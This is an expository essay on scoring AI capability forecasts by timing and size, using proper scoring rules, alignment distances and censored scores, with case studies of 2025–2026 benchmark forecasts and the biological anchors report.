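Bayesian methods express the added assumption as a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible shape or warp before the data are seen. In *Bayesian Framework for Simultaneous Registration and Estimation of Noisy, Sparse and Fragmented*, Matuk, Bharath and colleagues (2019) present a method for curves with few points or missing stretches, and they acknowledge that it relies on strongly informative priors about amplitude. One version learns the typical shapes from complete curves of the same kind, and the other uses the number of peaks and valleys a curve should have. Knowing that a rising curve has no peaks helps little, so a scorer would need the complete curves. Older benchmarks that have reached their ceilings are the obvious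 source, if new benchmarks can be expected to rise in the same way.

Kim and colleagues put the prior on the warp instead. They divide the window into intervals and give each a random share of the total time, with the shares adding up to one. This keeps the ends fixed, so a low final score on an unfinished rise would still count as amplitude. Their method updates the estimates whenever a whole new curve arrives, such as another year of drought measurements near a Californian river. It does not update the alignment of a single curve as it unfolds, which someone following a capability forecast from month to month would need.

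Bayesian methods have the advantage of producing a range of possible splits instead of one. If the range shifts when a scorer makes reasonable changes to the prior, the record contains little information about whether progress was late or small.

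## Scoring forecasts stated as probabilities

Many forecasters give probabilities rather than a single curve. They might state the probability that the best score will pass 70 by December, or a spread of dates for the Automated Coder. Such a forecast is rarely just early or just too high, because it usually gives some probability to what happened. The scorer has to judge how the forecaster distributed the probability, using a method that gives forecasters no reason to state probabilities they don't believe.

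### Proper scores

A score for a probability forecast is a penalty S(F, y), where F is the stated distribution and y is the outcome. The score is proper if honesty minimises the expected penalty. For a forecaster who believes the distribution is G, this means

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G,

for every other distribution F they might state. The score is strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the minimum.

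Some plausible scores fail this test. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 products that each fail after some number of months, and compared forecasters who knew different amounts about each product. One of the scores they tried, the linear score, rewards the probability density that a forecaster placed on the actual failure date. The forecaster who did best on this score predicted failures too early and too confidently, yet beat one who had the same information and used it correctly.

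The usual proper score for a continuous quantity is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx.

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 if not. Each x therefore defines a yes/no question. The Brier score for that question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the answer, and CRPS adds up these scores over all x. CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*).

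Forecasters can't improve their expected CRPS by stating probabilities other than the ones they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the score on date 4 will be either 50 or 70, with equal probability, and says so. If the score is 50, F(x) is ½ instead of 1 between 50 and 70, so the CRPS is 20 × ¼ = 5 points. It is also 5 if the score is 70. If the forecaster had put 100% on 70, the CRPS would be 20 or 0, an average of 10. Putting 90% on 70 would give 16.2 or 0.2, an average of 8.2.

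Metaculus, a forecasting platform, used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, to grade forecasts on 88 of its questions about AI. The median of its users' forecasts scored 0.096, while a forecast that treated every value in a question's range as equally likely scored 0.172. Metaculus rescales each range to run from 0 to 1, so if a question about a date covers 20 years, 0.096 corresponds to nearly two years. An error of the same size therefore gets a lower score on a question with a wider range.

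### Value forecasts and date forecasts in one table

A frontier curve never falls. "The frontier has reached level c by date t" and "the date of reaching c is no later than t" are therefore the same event, and a forecaster needs only one probability, p(c, t), for both. Suppose forecaster A gives equal probability to curves F and L of the five-point example, so that progress will either be on time or one step late:

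| Probability of having reached | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Each column is a forecast of the score on one date, and each row is a forecast of the date of reaching one level. A forecaster who gives a 40% chance of reaching a score of 70 by date 4 when asked about scores, but 60% when asked about dates, has contradicted themselves.

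The two kinds of question also share one total penalty. Let r(c, t) be 1 if the frontier had in fact reached c by t, and 0 if it had not. On date t, the stated probability that the score is below c is 1 − p(c, t). Squaring removes the change of sign, so the CRPS of the value forecast is

∫ [p(c, t) − r(c, t)]² dc.

At level c, the stated probability that the date is no later than t is p(c, t) itself, so the CRPS of the date forecast is

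∫ [p(c, t) − r(c, t)]² dt.

Adding up the first over all dates gives the same double integral as adding up the second over all levels. This holds for any fixed window of dates and levels if the date forecasts exclude everything after the window closes. If the forecaster is certain of one curve, p is always 0 or 1 and the total is the area between the forecast and observed curves. The equal-area result for single curves is therefore a special case.

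The area between F and L is 55. Forecaster A gave a probability of ½ throughout that region, so if L happens, A's total penalty is 55/4 = 13.75. If S happens, the penalty for that region is the same, but S also drops below L after date 4. This adds an area of 7 where A was certain and wrong, which brings the total to 20.75.

If every date and level counts, a consistent forecaster gets the same total whether they answer in dates or scores. But this equality does not divide the error into timing and magnitude, because each part of the error belongs to both a date and a level. The location of the error is more informative than the total. All of A's extra penalty under S falls after date 4, at levels between 50 and 70, where S had fallen behind even the late curve.

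The table also leaves out how one date depends on another. Suppose another forecaster gives equal probability to 20, 30, 50, 50, 70 and to 20, 20, 30, 70, 80. This produces exactly the same table as A's on the five dates, so no score computed from the table can distinguish the two forecasters. But A expects any delay to last, while the other forecaster expects either a good start and then a pause, or a late start and then a leap of 40 points. Pic and colleagues point out that, in general, scores applied to one quantity at a time cannot detect how the quantities depend on each other, and a constant delay is a claim about that dependence.

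Scoring the gain from date 3 to date 4 does separate the two forecasters. A predicts a gain of 20 with certainty, and the other predicts 0 or 40. If L happens, the gain is 20, so A's CRPS is 0 and the other forecaster's is 10. The energy score extends CRPS to all the dates at once and is strictly proper, but Pic and colleagues cite several studies in which it responded only weakly to errors in dependence.

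### Incentives under alignment distances

Plain dynamic time warping (DTW) is a bad way to reward forecasters because it forgives large delays as well as small ones. DTW is a sensible way to check whether a model has learned the shape of a signal, and *BrainDyn* (2026), which presents a model of brain activity, reports it because it forgives small delays.

Suppose a benchmark score will jump once, from 20 to 80, and stay there. DTW matches repeated values without penalty, so every forecast with a jump of the right height inside the window scores a perfect zero, whatever the date of the jump. A forecaster who knows the date therefore cannot get a better score by stating it.

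DTW can also reward forecasters for predicting something they think is unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the score stays at 20 through date 5, and a 10% chance each to a jump on dates 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their median for every date is 20. Ordinary absolute error favours a flat forecast at 20, which has an expected error of 60, against 72 for predicting a jump on date 5. Under DTW, the flat forecast still has an expected distance of 60. The forecast of a jump on date 5 has a distance of zero if a jump happens on any of the four dates and 60 if none happens, so its expected distance is 0.6 × 60 = 36. The forecaster therefore does best under DTW by predicting a jump on date 5, even though they give that date only a 10% chance.

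The amplitude part of the elastic distance has a similar weakness. For two rising curves, it depends only on their total gains, so a forecaster scored by it would only need to get the total right. SAL, a method from weather forecasting, scores the structure, amplitude and location of rainfall separately, which is close to the split between size and timing. According to Pic and colleagues, none of its three components is proper in the version for probabilistic forecasts. The components use the forecast's mean in formulas that the true mean does not minimise, so even a perfect forecast can score worse than an imperfect one.

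An alignment can still help diagnose errors once the forecasts are in. *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (2020) ignores the DTW cost and uses only the warping path to see how far forecasts of a geomagnetic index are shifted in time. It also limits the matching to the forecast horizon.

### Proper scores for chosen features

The sound alternative is to pick features of the curve and apply a proper score to each. Pic and colleagues show why this works. Let T be a rule that takes a curve and returns a feature, such as its final level or the date on which it crosses 50. The scorer applies T to every possible curve in the forecast and to the record, and then applies a proper score S:

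S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).

If the record follows distribution G, then its feature follows T(G), and stating T(G) gives the best expected score under S. The new score is therefore proper. It is strictly proper if S is strictly proper and T never gives two different curves the same value. A weighted sum of proper scores is also proper if no weight is negative.

Forecaster B, unlike A, expects either F or S, with equal probability. These are their CRPS values for two features:

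| Outcome | Feature | Forecaster A (F or L) | Forecaster B (F or S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Date of crossing 50 | 0.25 steps | 0.25 steps |
| L | Final level | 2.5 points | 6 points |
| S | Date of crossing 50 | 0.25 steps | 0.25 steps |
| S | Final level | 16.5 points | 6 points |

The final level distinguishes A from B, but the crossing date does not, because L and S both reach 50 on date 4. However, a forecaster scored only on the final level could claim anything about the earlier dates without hurting their score. Each feature leaves out the rest of the curve, so scores based on useful features are rarely strictly proper.

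The features are not pure measures of timing and magnitude either, since S also crosses 50 late and L also ends low. A scorer can get closer to the intended split by fixing a reference curve in advance, then fitting a delay and a gain relative to it for each possible curve and for the record. Scoring the fitted delay and gain with CRPS is then proper. Aligning the forecast directly with the record is not guaranteed to be proper, because the scoring rule would depend on the outcome. The CRPS score is proper even if the fitted delay is a biased estimate, but the straight-line ambiguity remains.

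Adding the feature scores together requires deciding how many points a step of delay is worth. Pic and colleagues allow sums of scores with different units but recommend looking at several scores separately. They also warn that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, since propriety guarantees only that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution.

### Dates that have not arrived

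Scorers often want to grade a date forecast before the event has happened. Grading only the milestones that systems have already reached is improper. Taggart and colleagues tried this on their simulated products after four months, when about 21% had failed. The forecaster who predicted failures too early scored 0.24, and the equally well-informed one with the correct distribution scored 0.32 (lower is better). The first forecaster scored better because only early failures counted. Grading a set of AI milestones this way would favour whoever expected everything soon.

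A proper solution is to stop the CRPS integral at the scoring date τ:

∫ from 0 to τ of [F(s) − 1{s ≥ t}]² ds,

where t is the date of the event. If the event has not happened by τ, the indicator is zero throughout, so the forecaster pays for any probability they put on earlier dates. How they spread the rest over later dates makes no difference. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance each to the ends of 2026, 2027, 2028 and 2029, and no system has reached the milestone by the end of 2028. The penalty is then (¼)² for 2027 plus (½)² for 2028, or 0.31 years.

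The cut-off can change which forecaster scores better. In the simulation, a well-informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one with a cut-off of six months (0.38 against 0.44, where lower is better). With a cut-off of 12 months, the order reversed (0.94 against 0.92). Both rankings are legitimate, since each shows who forecast better up to that date, but a scorer who chooses the cut-off afterwards can determine which forecaster ranks first.

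*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed an older remedy, the Survival-CRPS, and described it as proper, but it favours early forecasts. It applies the full CRPS if the event has happened by the cut-off, and otherwise penalises only the probability placed before the cut-off. Probability placed after the cut-off is therefore penalised only if the event happens before it. With a cut-off of two months, the too-early forecaster in Taggart and colleagues' simulation again scored better than the correct one.

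Many forecasters give only a median date. A scorer can still grade it by replacing any date after τ with τ, in both the forecast and the outcome, and taking the absolute difference. Suppose three forecasts give medians of mid-2029, mid-2031 and mid-2040 for the same milestone. If no system has reached it by the end of 2028, all three score zero. If none has by the end of 2030, the first scores a year and a half and the other two still score zero. The same approach works for other quantiles, but Taggart and colleagues prove that no such method exists for a mean date, which depends on how late the latest possible dates are.

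Sometimes nobody knows when observation will stop, for instance because a benchmark may be retired. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, handle this by averaging the cut-off score over the possible stopping dates, with weights that do not depend on the forecast. Their method assumes that, given what is known about each case, the stopping date is unrelated to the date of the event. This assumption is doubtful for AI benchmarks, because people tend to lose interest in a benchmark once scores approach its ceiling, which is also when systems reach the highest milestones. Fixing the scoring date in advance avoids the problem.

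### The median of many curves

Forecasters who simulate many possible futures often publish only a median line and a band around it, calculated separately for each date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020) show in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* that this kind of summary can understate the peaks. They imagine an island where everything about a coming epidemic is known except when it will arrive. Every simulated epidemic peaks at more than 4,000 cases, but the date-by-date summary suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000, because on any one date most of the epidemics are not at their peak. The problem also appeared in real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in Denmark, where 67% of the peaks in one set of 500 curves were above the 75th percentile for their day.

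Taking the median of rising curves is safer as long as the curves do not cross. Copies of one rising curve with different delays never cross, so their median is the copy with the middle delay. The mean is less safe because averaging curves that jump on different dates produces a gradual rise.

Once rising curves cross, the median can mislead as well:

| | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | Date 5 |
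|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump, then a stall | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Late jump | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Small step, then a late jump | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Median for each date | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

Each of the three curves has a jump of at least 40 points, but the median never gains more than 20 in a step because it follows different curves on different dates. If the record contains a jump of 40, a scorer who looks only at the median will conclude that the forecaster failed to predict a jump that large, although all three curves had one.

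Juul and colleagues suggest two replacements. The first is a curve box plot, which ranks whole curves by how often they stay inside the region spanned by a random sample of the others and shows the region covered by the most central ones. The second is the share of curves in which some event happens, such as at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row. In the table above, the share with a jump of at least 40 points is 100%. Such a share is a probability forecast for the event, so a scorer can grade it with the Brier score. Neither replacement can be computed if the forecaster publishes only the median and the band.

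### When two proper scores disagree

Metaculus combines its users' AI forecasts into a community median and a Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people with good records and makes the result more extreme. On 64 yes/no questions, the Metaculus Prediction beat the median, with a Brier score of 0.182 against 0.207. On 88 continuous questions it was slightly worse, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096. The two sets contained different questions, so the reversal might have nothing to do with the scoring rules.

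Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, removed that doubt by applying both kinds of score to the same forecasts. They asked 28 language models to predict quantities in simulated strategy games, such as a civilisation's treasury or territory. Each model gave five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The researchers calculated the CRPS from these quantiles. They also used them to derive the probability that the quantity would exceed the median outcome, and graded that probability with the Brier score.

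The study then compared each model's forecasting accuracy with its general capability on Epoch AI's index. For the four quantities that often decline during a game, capability had a rank correlation of +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with CRPS. More capable models therefore tended to forecast better by one proper score and worse by the other.

Merrill and colleagues trace this to the upper tail of the forecasts. When a quantity was growing fast, more capable models raised their 90th percentile and left their 10th percentile roughly unchanged. When the growth ended, the 90th percentile was far above the outcome. A question about a single threshold measures how likely a model thinks the quantity is to exceed it, but not by how much.

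In an invented example of this effect, two forecasters predict a time horizon, and the yes/no question is whether it will exceed 50 hours. One gives equal probability to 40 and 60 hours, and the other gives 70% to 40 hours and 30% to 400 hours. The outcome is 40 hours.

| Forecast | Brier score at 50 hours | CRPS in hours | CRPS in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on 40, 50% on 60 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.15 |
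| 70% on 40, 30% on 400 | 0.09 | 32.4 | 0.30 |

The second forecaster scores better on the yes/no question but much worse on CRPS. Measuring in doublings narrows the gap from more than sixfold to twofold, so the choice of scale matters here too. On a benchmark capped at 100%, the upper tail of a forecast can worsen the score much less.

Merrill and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the threshold, using 1,339 measles seasons in US states. For forecasts 16 weeks ahead, more capable models did better on the Brier score at all nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the outcomes, but worse on CRPS. They conclude that the choice of threshold does not explain the reversal. This holds within the range they tested, but CRPS sums the Brier scores over every threshold, so much of the penalty probably came from thresholds above the 90th percentile, which few outcomes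 reached but some forecasts did. They recommend using CRPS or extending the Brier thresholds into the upper tail.

It is unclear how far the result applies to frontier curves. On one simulated quantity that can never fall, the number of technologies a civilisation has, the more capable models were slightly better on CRPS too (+0.22). They were clearly better (+0.61) on artificial series that grew linearly and then crashed. The reversal seems to occur only when fast growth is followed by a break. A frontier curve can't crash, but it can flatten after growing exponentially, and Merrill and colleagues did not isolate that case. A company that needs safeguards at one capability threshold may still care most about the Brier score at that threshold, but a company deciding how much to spend on those safeguards also has to consider how far above the threshold the forecast went.

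## AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored in time and in size

Most published AI forecasts give one value for one date. To score errors in timing as well as in size, we need the date when the frontier first reached the predicted value, which graders rarely record. For several forecasts about 2025 and 2026, the public record is good enough to estimate both errors, at least roughly.

### The forecasts and the crossing dates

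AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people on their forecasts for 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, according to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025). The respondents were fairly junior, according to Epoch AI. Of the 73% who claimed experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. The sample was also not neutral, since half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

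Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical model instead. They used a straight line to predict a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, from its release date, and then an S-curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. Of the six such methods they tested on 38 older models, they chose this one, which had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for frontier models. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench they made one forecast for models in a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) and another for the best public scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one, so only the second forecast is comparable with the frontier record.

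The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. On 8 May 2026, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

Most of the crossing dates are ranges. On 8 May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues reported that the best OSWorld score was about halfway to the median forecast, and the highest Cybench score they mentioned was 45%, for OpenAI's o1. By the end of the year, AI systems had passed the median forecast on every benchmark except SWE-bench Verified, so those crossings happened between the two dates. For Cybench, the range ends in late November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. According to Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who took the survey, that model solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic ran, or 82%.

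Figures in italics are arithmetic on the published values, not results that the forecasters reported.

| Forecast | Predicted | Observed | Magnitude error | Frontier reached the predicted value | Progress was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, RE-Bench | 1.1, end of 2025 | 1.13 | *−0.03* | *May to December 2025* | *0 to 8 months early* |
| Survey, SWE-bench Verified | 88%, end of 2025 | 80.9% | *+7.1 points* | *After 2025, if at all* | *Late* |
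| Survey, Cybench | 62%, end of 2025 | 82% | *−20 points* | *May to November 2025* | *1 to 8 months early* |
| Survey, OSWorld | 60%, end of 2025 | 72.6% | *−12.6 points* | *May to December 2025* | *0 to 8 months early* |
| Survey, FrontierMath | 40%, end of 2025 | 40.7% | *−0.7 points* | *May to December 2025* | *0 to 8 months early* |
| Survey, combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion, end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | *−$14.4 billion* | *About August 2025, at steady growth* | *About 5 months early* |
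| Pimpale and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 87%, January 2026 | 80.9% | *+6.1 points* | *After 2025, if at all* | *Late* |
| Pimpale and colleagues, Cybench | 66%, January 2026 | 82% | *−16 points* | *May to November 2025* | *1 to 8 months early* |
| Pimpale and colleagues, RE-Bench | 0.73, January 2026 | 1.13 | *−0.40* | *During 2025* | *0 to 12 months early* |
| Forecasting Research Institute, public | 3 hours, end of 2026 | Not yet known | – | By 8 May 2026 | *At least 8 months early* |
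| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 3.4 hours, end of 2026 | Not yet known | – | *Late May 2026, on trend* | *About 7 months early* |

For the forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues, the observed value is the record at the end of 2025. The revenue date assumes a constant growth rate from $6.4 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2024. The experts' date assumes that the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR.

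The ranges show that a forecast with an accurate value can still have a large timing error. The FrontierMath median missed by less than a percentage point, but if a model had reached 40% in May and progress had then stalled, the forecast would have been just as accurate in value and almost eight months off in timing.

The horizon dates are less precise than they look. The public's forecast of 3 hours and the measured 3 hours 6 minutes differ by 3%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at METR's recent rates.

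### Where size and time rank the misses differently

To compare the survey's misses in time, we need single dates instead of ranges, so we make the simplest assumption, that each benchmark score rose in a straight line through 2025. On OSWorld, the line gives 41% at the end of April, close to the 42% that is "about halfway" to the forecast, so the assumption is reasonable there. SWE-bench Verified never reached the forecast, so we measure its lag from the date when a straight line from 62%, the best single-attempt score at the end of 2024, to the predicted 88% would have passed 80.9%. All the figures in this table are calculated.

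| Survey question | Miss as a share of the outcome | Miss in time |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 47% too low | 5 months early |
| Cybench | 24% too low | 6.5 months early |
| OSWorld | 17% too low | 3.1 months early |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9% too high | 3.3 months late |
| RE-Bench | 3% too low | 0.7 months early |
| FrontierMath | 2% too low | 0.5 months early |

The revenue forecast had the largest error in size, but the Cybench forecast probably had the largest in time. Revenue almost quintupled in a year, so a forecast of half the true figure was only five months behind. The OSWorld forecast missed by about twice as much as the SWE-bench Verified forecast but was not further behind in time, because the OSWorld record rose by 48 points over the year while the SWE-bench forecast rose by only 26. Which of the two was further behind depends on the starting value, since starting the SWE-bench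 forecast from 55%, the first figure respondents saw, shortens its lag to 2.6 months.

A question about dates can also distinguish forecasters who score almost equally well on a question about values. The institute's three groups gave medians for METR's horizon at the end of 2026 that differ by at most half an hour. Their medians for the date of an eight-hour horizon ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2037 among the public. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 to 4.5 months after May 2026, it passed eight hours in October or November of that year. The superforecasters' median would then be more than a year too late, and the public's more than ten years too late.

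Scoring by date was more lenient than scoring by value for Pimpale and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified forecasts. Their value forecast was 6 points too high at the end of 2025. They also predicted that scores would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and at the end of 2025 it was too early to call that median wrong.

The score on a yes/no question with a deadline does not depend on how long before the deadline the event happens. The survey's median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would rate one of its models a "medium" cybersecurity risk by the end of 2025. OpenAI gave its Deep Research agent that rating before replacing its risk framework in April, more than eight months before the deadline. The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 whether the event happens in February or on the last day of December.

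### When the ceiling sets the size of the miss

The size of the miss on SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of how wrong the forecasters were about AI. Some of them argued that scores rise quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of the curve, and so predicted values near 90%. Epoch AI has run many models on the benchmark, and together they have solved 87% of the problems at least once. If the practical ceiling is about 87%, a forecast of 88% was a forecast of saturation. Forecasters who expected saturation by June, saturation by December, or far stronger models would all have answered about 88% and missed by 7 points.

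Log-odds are meant to correct for a ceiling, but the scorer has to know where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 100%, the miss on SWE-bench Verified is 0.55, almost the same as OSWorld's 0.57. With a ceiling of 90%, the SWE-bench Verified miss is 1.60, and with 87% it is undefined because the forecast lies above the ceiling.

RE-Bench scores have no fixed maximum, because a score of 1 represents a strong reference solution that a system can beat. The estimated limits of its seven tasks average 1.82, and some respondents predicted a higher score than that for the end of 2025. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered the limit. If the estimate is right, no date would have made those forecasts correct, so their error cannot be measured in months.

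OSWorld's ceiling is less clear. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, almost exactly the final AI score, but they were tested before a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks. The 48-point rise is therefore the difference between scores on two rather different tests.

### Wrong starting values that look like wrong growth rates

Suppose a forecaster assumes a starting value F₀ and a growth rate g, while the true values are O₀ and r. After a time T, the miss on a logarithmic scale is

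ln(O/F) = ln(O₀/F₀) + (r − g)·T.

The first term comes from the starting value and the second from the growth rate. An outcome on a single date gives only their sum, but we can separate them if we also know what the forecasters believed at the start. Many people who have only the sum blame the growth rate.

The survey gave respondents a combined revenue of $4.7 billion for the end of 2024, of which $3.6 billion was OpenAI's figure from August. The median forecast of $16 billion is 3.4 times that. Measured from $4.7 billion, revenue grew 6.5-fold during 2025, so forecasters seem to have been wildly wrong about growth. Measured from the better estimate of $6.4 billion, it grew 4.75-fold, and the miss divides as

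ln(30.4/16) = ln(6.4/4.7) + ln(4.75/3.40), or 0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33.

About half of the error therefore comes from the starting value. Cotra predicted $17 billion and thinks she multiplied the number she was given, so with a corrected baseline her forecast would have been only somewhat too low. Epoch AI puts less blame on the baseline. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

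The even split also assumes that respondents applied their growth rate to 12 months. Anyone who noticed that OpenAI's figure dated from August would have allowed for 16 months, and 3.4-fold growth over 16 months is about 2.5-fold a year. Those respondents' error was entirely in the growth rate, because they had already accounted for the age of the baseline.

The organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent predicted a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% gives 72%, so the outdated starting value accounts for about half of the 20-point miss. Respondents' explanations suggest that some of the rest arose because many expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark, which would attract scrutiny.

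The starting value for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high. Some respondents reasoned from o3's 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues later decided not to count because the model had five attempts at each problem. The best single-attempt score at the time was 62%. A respondent who forecast a rise from 71.7% to 88% expected a gain of 16.3 points, which from 62% would lead to 78.3%, slightly below the outcome. That respondent's forecast was too high only because its starting value was too high. Others started from 55% and overestimated progress, expecting a gain of 33 points when the true gain from 62% was 19.

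The combined median forecast for FrontierMath came within a point of the outcome, but it hid errors in both directions. The median was about 30 points too low among forecasts made before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those made afterwards. The later group started from OpenAI's measurement of o3, about 24%, whereas Epoch AI's own tests put it nearer 18.7%. Epoch AI's tests also decided the final score, so roughly half of the later group's overestimate came from the difference between the two evaluators' results.

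The panel's horizon forecasts look like another case. The survey gave a baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. Extending METR's long-run trend, a doubling every 207 days, to the end of the year gives 3.5 hours, exactly the superforecasters' median. But METR had tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, before the survey opened, and had not yet published the result, a horizon of 3.1 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 to 4.5 months, it will be 10 to 14 hours at the end of 2026, which is 1.6 to 2 doublings above the experts' median. About one of those doublings had already happened when the survey began, and the rest would be an error in the growth rate.

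Other forecasts of the same quantity were too high. The AI Futures Project says that on a central trajectory as fast as AI 2027, the 80% horizon reaches about three working weeks (around 120 hours) by the end of 2026. That is at least three doublings above the same extrapolation.

Cotra forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. If recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal relays, the horizon passed her median at least six weeks before the end of the year and is close to her 80th percentile. She had expected METR to need new tasks to measure even 24 hours. METR did add longer tasks, so her forecast and the outcome are based on different sets of tasks.

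### Opposite misses from one model

Pimpale and colleagues used a two-step method, so an error can be traced to one of the steps. They first predicted a rating, which rises in a straight line over time, and then a score, which follows an S-curve in the rating. The log-odds of the predicted score therefore rise by the same amount every month. For SWE-bench Verified they predicted 87% in January 2026 and 90% around March, a rise in log-odds of about 0.15 a month. At that rate, the forecast passed the recorded 80.9% around October 2025, so the record was about three months late.

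The same calculation for Cybench uses their predictions of 66% in January 2026 and 90% that December. That path reaches the observed 82% in about July 2026, so the score came six months early. For RE-Bench, they assumed a ceiling of 1.67 and predicted 0.73 in January 2026 and 1 that December. That path reaches the observed 1.13 in about May 2027, some 17 months after a model scored it. These estimates are rough because the dates are medians from resampled data, given only to the month. Still, the 95% interval for reaching 1 on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so even that miss may fall within what the forecasters thought possible.

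One benchmark is late and two are early, so at least part of the error must come from the second step or the scaffolds. If only the first step had been wrong, ratings would have been ahead of the line or behind it, and every benchmark would be off by the same number of months in the same direction.

The researchers had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the extra computation that reasoning models use while answering. The Cybench and RE-Bench results are consistent with that warning. The RE-Bench forecast also assumed little effort to get the best performance from each model. In the researchers' SWE-bench forecasts, using the best scaffolds instead of a simple one makes the forecast date about two years earlier.

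SWE-bench Verified might fit the same explanation if its ceiling is lower than the 100% assumed in the forecast. Scaling the forecast to a ceiling of 90% lowers it from 87% to about 78%, slightly below the outcome. Results on all three benchmarks would then have been ahead of the forecast. The correction is crude because refitting the curve with a lower ceiling would also change its slope, but it shows that the one late result may be due more to the benchmark's ceiling than to the pace of progress.

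### How biological anchors got the pace wrong

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, one of the most influential forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), offers a longer chain of causes to follow. She compared the computation available for training AI with several guesses at how much AGI would require, some of them based on the human brain. She counted "effective" compute, which rises when companies use more computation and also when better algorithms get more out of it. If available compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by m every year, it reaches a requirement R after

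ln(R/C₀) / ln(m) years.

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report gave a median date of 2053 for transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she and Tom Davidson, who later extended the model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 report card by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the actual growth at 10.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute therefore grew ln(10.7)/ln(3.6) = 1.85 times as fast as forecast.

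Most of the error comes from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The later estimate was 200%, or a factor of 3. That difference accounts for ln(3/1.3) = 0.84 of a total logarithmic error of 1.09, or 77%. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close.

Astral Codex Ten reprints the passage behind Cotra's 30% a year. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra doubled the halving time, to about 32 months, because researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow, well-defined test, which nobody could do for a transformative AI.

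| Step | Efficiency gain per year | Share of the algorithmic error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for frontier AI, from later data | 200% | – |
| AlexNet result in Hernandez and Brown | 68% | *69%* |
| Cotra's adjusted value | 30% | *31%* |

About two-thirds of the error in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came from the evidence and a third from her adjustment. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this component and that many readers would want to change her assumptions. Her estimate was within the range of 13 to 36 months suggested by an older study of six other fields.

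When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Dividing the 23 years from 2020 to 2043 by the pace of 1.85 gives 2032, so a change of pace accounts for most of that shift. Crox measured an error in an input to the model. The timing error of the original forecast is still unknown because AGI has not arrived.

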